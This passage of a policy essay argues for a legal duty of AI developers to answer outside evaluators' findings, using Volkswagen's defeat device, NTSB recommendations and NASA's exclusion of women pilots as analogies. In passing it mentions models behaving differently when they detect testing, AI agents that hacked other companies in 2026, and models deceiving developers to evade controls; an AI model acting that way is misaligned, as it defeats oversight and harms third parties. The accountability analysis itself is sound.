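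NASA would have found it hard to use the women's physiological results, because the clinic had never published them and Lovelace had died in 1965. NASA ran its own study in 1973 to learn how women would respond to weightlessness on the Shuttle. Its Ames centre in California kept a group of Air Force flight nurses in bed for about two weeks and measured the effects.

The class of 1978 included NASA's first three Black astronauts as well as its first six women. NASA admitted both groups in the same month, after the same change in the law and the same request from Fletcher, although nobody had run a private medical programme to prove that Black pilots were fit for space. The comparison is imperfect, because Dwight's rejection had drawn attention to the exclusion of Black pilots, much as Cobb's campaign had for women. It still suggests that NASA would have chosen women at about the same time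 even if Lovelace had never tested any.

The tests might have had more influence if Lovelace had published the results in full. In September 1972 NASA was finally asking how to select women, and a report on all nineteen women he examined, including the six who did not pass, would have been an obvious place to start. Evaluators of AI models face the same risk when a confidentiality agreement prevents them from publishing their data. A developer may revise its rules years after setting a finding aside, and by then the people who remember the finding may have left.

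## What can oblige a developer to answer

In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests in which two Volkswagen diesel cars polluted far more than American law allowed. Volkswagen offered other explanations until September 2015, when it admitted the real cause after regulators had threatened to keep its next diesels off the market.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, cannot make that kind of threat. But the Department of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days, even if it does not intend to act on them.

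As of December 2026, a few governments have some of the power over AI developers that the regulators had over Volkswagen, but none of the main laws gives an outside evaluator the right to a written answer.

### How Volkswagen came to confess

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid for the road tests. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), members of the university's team, put the award at about $69,000, just over a third of the budget they had proposed. The researchers fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them around San Diego, Los Angeles and San Francisco. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third, a BMW, met the limits, and the Congressional Research Service's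 *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016) pointed out that the standard was therefore technically achievable.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a repair. California's clean air regulator tested repaired cars and found them still well over the emissions limit. Diana DeGette, a Democrat from Colorado, recounted these events at a House hearing in October 2015. She said that by July 2015, California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told the company that they would not approve its 2016 diesels unless it could explain the emissions. Volkswagen then confessed that its software recognised an official test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. NACS's *Volkswagen CEO Goes Before Congress* (2015) dates the confession to a meeting with both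 regulators on 3 September.

The threat worked because nobody can sell a car in the United States without an EPA certificate, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. The EPA did not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models. By June 2016, the company had agreed to a partial settlement of $14.7 billion.

The university already had good evidence in May 2014. Regulators took about fourteen months to attach a consequence to it, and Volkswagen then took about two months to explain itself. The Associated Press' *VW executive* (2015) also links the confession to the refusal of approval. Volkswagen had to explain the figures or lose its diesel sales, so the EPA did not have to prove that anyone had cheated.

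Certificates alone had not been enough, though. Volkswagen obtained them for seven model years because its cars passed the tests in the laboratory. The regulators started looking for the software only after outsiders tested the cars on the road. AI evaluators have the same reason to vary their tests, since a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### A right to a reply

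The NTSB cannot withhold a certificate, but the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to tell the board whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the limit to 30 days for urgent recommendations. The reply must include a proposed timetable for anything the department will adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The board publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free database. The secretary also reports to Congress each year on airline safety recommendations that the department has refused or not finished, and explains any missed deadlines.

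In one exchange that ended in 2025, the board asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to define "aerial work" in its regulations, because operators could use the vague term to claim an exemption. The FAA replied that its guidance to inspectors was enough and that it would do nothing more. The board disagreed and closed the recommendation as "unacceptable action". The FAA did not have to change anything, but anyone can read what the board asked for and why the FAA refused.

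According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board closed 113 recommendations that year with an acceptable result and 12 with an unacceptable one, an acceptance rate of 90%. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives lower totals for the same year, 67 and 9, but almost the same rate. FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives* quotes a rate of more than 80% for the board's first five decades.

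Breaking these rates down by recipient gives no sign that the duty to respond raises acceptance. Agencies of the Department of Transportation, which the 90-day limit covers, account for 27 of the acceptable closures and 6 of the unacceptable ones, or 82% acceptable. For all other recipients, including manufacturers, states and the Coast Guard, the figures are 86 and 6, or 93%. This doesn't show that the duty is useless, because the Department's agencies probably get harder requests. A manufacturer can rewrite a manual, while the FAA has to justify the cost of a major new rule.

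The rates also leave out recommendations that are still open. At the end of 2025, the department's agencies had 186 open recommendations with responses the board considered unacceptable, about seven times as many as they had closed acceptably that year. In *Up in the Air*, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues found fifteen open recommendations to the FAA that were more than ten years old. The board has repeated its request for flight data recorders on charter and similar flights five times since 2016, prompted by later accidents in which at least 19 people died.

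Yet the same department can act quickly. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board issued urgent recommendations in March and says the secretary acted on them immediately. The duty to respond was the same in both cases, so the difference in speed probably came from public attention and the cost of the change.

Even a bare reply would have helped the women pilots. If Lovelace had sent NASA a formal recommendation when he announced Cobb's results in August 1960, a 90-day limit would have required an answer by November. NASA would presumably have cited its requirement for jet test pilots. The other women would then have known about the requirement before they arranged to go to Pensacola, and before two of them quit their jobs.

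### What governments can demand in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers close to the EPA's. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include the models behind the main chatbots. Under Articles 91 to 93 it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for refusing access or giving misleading information.

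An outside evaluator cannot start this process alone. The Act creates a panel of independent scientists that can send the Commission a formal alert about a model, and companies that build products on a model can file complaints. Other people can write to the Commission, but it does not have to act. If the Commission puts the evaluator's question to the developer in a formal request, the developer has to answer. Persuading the Commission to ask is therefore an evaluator's best legal route to a reply in Europe.

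The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They also promise to send the Commission any available reports from these evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

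The break-ins of summer 2026 are an early test of the Commission's powers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was studying the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. The companies have therefore answered the Commission, though the public does not yet know what they said.

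Constantin also reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these accidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. This exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were real, but the drafters were thinking of planned trials, not an escape from a laboratory. If the developers win this argument, the Commission will have little power over testing before release, when an outside warning could do the most good.

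An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, and expressly created no licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

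That resembles the EPA's power, except that the limit Volkswagen broke was published. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without a published standard, an evaluator cannot tell which findings would lead the government to act.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also signed voluntary commitments with the White House in September 2026. According to a December Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they must hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore have no common standard to audit against for the first month, but they could still usefully check whether each company follows its own policy.

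California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also describe how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents to that office.

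Few test results would qualify as incidents, though. The definition covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. Apollo Research's 2025 warning about an early Claude Opus 4 came from such an evaluation. An outsider would do better to show that a developer had broken its own framework, because the state's attorney general can sue over that.

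New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

| Rule or agreement | Who can evaluate | What an outside finding triggers | Whom the developer must answer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission or experts it appoints | Nothing automatic. The Commission may investigate, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. | The Commission, if it asks | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The model may also have to leave the market. |
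| White House accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | No reported rule | No reported rule | None in a voluntary agreement |
| June 2026 order and US export controls | The US government | No published rule | The government, in practice | Loss of permission to offer the model |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | The developer, which must disclose the part outsiders played | Nothing automatic. The attorney general may sue if the finding shows a breach of the law. | The state, about incidents | Up to $1 million for each violation |
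| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer | Nothing automatic | The state, about incidents | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

The size of the penalty matters when an answer might delay a release. Suppose a new model would bring in $10 million a day. A $1 million fine is less than three hours of sales, so a developer that cared only about money would pay it rather than wait a week. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, the European maximum is $1.5 billion. A one-in-ten chance of paying that would justify a delay of up to fifteen days.

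### Pressure without a law

Publicity had little effect on Volkswagen while it was the only pressure. It worked better on IBM and Microsoft after the facial analysis audit, probably because the audit named competing products and gave customers a simple number to compare. A developer can more easily ignore a finding about one model when there are no figures for its rivals.

Customers can do roughly what the EPA did. Before signing, a hospital group that wants to buy access for thousands of staff can ask the developer to answer every published finding about the model. The developer would have good reason to write a few pages rather than lose the sale. But customers mostly ask about risks to themselves. The hospital group will want to know whether the model gets doses wrong, and has less reason to care whether a stranger could use it to attack a power station. Governments also buy AI, and they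 have to worry about both risks. They could put a duty to respond into their purchase contracts without passing a new law.

Insurers could make the same demand as a condition of cover. It would cost them almost nothing, and the answers would help them set premiums.

Evaluators can sometimes use investors' right to accurate statements. Whether or not METR prompted Anthropic's amended securities filing, a company that ignores an evaluator usually risks only criticism, but it risks a lawsuit if it misleads investors. This right helps evaluators only when the company sells shares to the public or is about to, and when the findings could affect the value of its shares.

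A developer's staff may be the only people who know that it has received a warning. They can insist that someone reply, and California's law protects those who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. But they can also lose the argument, or have their team dissolved in a reorganisation. Many own shares whose value depends on the next release. I don't expect staff to have much influence when a finding is ambiguous, but they may be decisive when it is clear and management is hiding it.

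### The case against binding findings

The main objection to a power to stop a release, rather than only require a written reply, is that the tests are not reliable enough. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It would flag about 14 models, nine or ten of them safe, so a law that let every flag block a release would block more safe models than dangerous ones.

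A second test improves this a good deal. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, about five models would fail both, four of them dangerous. Volkswagen's regulators also ran a second test, checking the cars themselves before they threatened the company. The arithmetic supports using one outside finding to require an answer from the developer and a retest, and leaving any decision to block a release to a regulator with more evidence. But independent errors are hard to get, since evaluators often share methods and may work with the same version of the model.

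Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for cars. Ninety days is a short time in the life of a car model, but it can be long enough for an AI developer to release a successor. The answer would then be useless, and forcing the developer to hold back a release for that long would be very expensive. A shorter deadline would keep the answer useful, and a rule can require a reply without delaying the release.

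Binding evaluations would also give developers more reason to influence the evaluators. A developer that could lose a release would look harder for a lenient auditor, hire away the strict ones and lobby over who could qualify. Staff who test models would feel pressure to find nothing, as Holden Karnofsky described under Anthropic's old pause commitment. Letting a regulator assign the evaluators would help, but then developers would have more reason to lobby the regulator. I think this is the best argument for starting with a duty that is easy to obey.

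A law may make one country's developer wait while a developer in another country goes ahead. Governments can limit this risk by regulating what is sold in their markets. The EPA did not have to regulate factories in Germany, because it controlled which cars could be sold in America. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. This approach fails for models with published weights, which people can download from anywhere, and for countries that would rather have the model than keep it out. The risk of falling behind is also a much weaker argument against requiring a reply than against requiring a pause, since no company will lose its lead by taking a week to reply.

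The aviation record suggests another reason to let the developer refuse. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told Featherston and colleagues that his agency had to weigh the costs of a new rule and the NTSB did not. An evaluator is in the NTSB's position because it looks for danger but does not pay for the remedy. Some of its requests will therefore be unreasonable, and a developer should be able to refuse those publicly, giving its reasons.

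### A minimal duty to respond

A workable law for AI could copy most of the American transport law but set a shorter deadline. A public body would register competent evaluators and receive their serious findings. That body could be the AI Office in Europe and, in California, the office that already receives incident reports. A finding would count as serious if it concerned a threshold in the developer's safety framework or a risk of death or very large damage.

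| Part of the duty | Minimal rule | How a developer could evade it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator files | The model version, settings, method and results, with one specific request | Forbid filing in the access contract | Make such clauses void |
| Who receives it | The developer and the public body, on the same day | Claim that the finding went to the wrong department | Start the clock when the public body receives it |
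| Deadline | 10 working days for an unreleased model, 30 calendar days for a released one | Give access so late that the release comes first | Make the developer disclose any unanswered finding when it releases the model |
| The answer | Adopt, adopt in part or refuse, with a timetable or reasons | Send polite phrases that avoid the finding | Let the public body return the answer once, then record it as no answer |
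| Publication | The finding, the answer and the current status, 30 days after the answer is due | Delete everything of interest as confidential | Let the public body read the full text and say whether the deletions were justified |
| Follow-up | A retest if the developer reports a repair | Rename the model or replace it with a similar one | Keep the finding open for successors until one passes the test |

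The developer would pay a fine for not replying or for giving a false answer, but not for replying with a refusal. The fine should grow with each day of delay, because the developer could treat a single small payment as a fee for not replying.

Some details would have to stay secret. If a finding describes a working way to bypass the safeguards against weapons advice, the public entry could give its severity and the date of the repair but omit the method. The public body would hold the withheld details.

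Answering findings would take little of a developer's time. If twenty registered evaluators each filed five serious findings a year, spread evenly across six developers, each developer would have about seventeen to answer. If each answer took one employee a week, that would be about a third of a full-time job. Repairs would take more work, but the developer would choose whether to make them.

The duty would have helped Britain's AI Security Institute, which could not verify OpenAI's final fix to GPT-5.5's safeguards. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to state which version of the safeguards it had released, and the finding would have stayed open until the institute tested that version. OpenAI could still have released the model on the same day.

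A developer that must answer every serious finding has a reason to invite fewer evaluators. It could give early access only to testers who rarely find anything, or to none. I left this evasion out of the table because I can see no complete remedy for it. It would help to apply the duty to findings about released models, since anyone can test those, and to require each system card to name the evaluators who asked for early access and did not receive it. A developer could still avoid outside findings before release unless a law also required outside testing.

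A duty to answer would not stop a developer from refusing every recommendation, but the developer would have to refuse each one publicly and give reasons that customers, journalists and regulators could compare with what happened later. The FAA has answered the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations on the public record for decades, and it still refuses some of them.

### NASA answered to Congress

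NASA did not change its astronaut requirements, although as a public agency it should have been easier to influence than a private company. Congress controlled its money, and Low had to defend the requirements to elected members who could question him for as long as they liked. But the members with power over NASA wanted to reach the moon as much as it did. An AI developer does not have even these obligations to the people who test its models.

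Cobb also could not take her results to a competitor, because no other American agency was sending people into space. The politicians she approached all supported the moon programme. An AI evaluator can approach large customers, insurers and regulators in several jurisdictions. Their interests differ, so a finding that the American government ignores may interest the European Commission or a bank.

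Competition makes developers harder to predict. A company that expects a rival's model next week has a strong reason not to wait, much as NASA did when it was competing with the Soviet Union. But customers can leave a company whose model has a known fault, a pressure NASA did not face. Private companies can also withhold far more information by calling it commercially sensitive, a reason Low could hardly have given the subcommittee for withholding NASA's selection requirements.

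House members questioned NASA's George Low in July 1962 and the head of Volkswagen's American business in October 2015. Neither hearing did much to change the decision it examined. Volkswagen had confessed a month before its hearing, because Congress had long ago made it illegal to sell a car without an emissions certificate. NASA began planning for women astronauts in 1972, the year Congress extended the ban on job discrimination to federal agencies.
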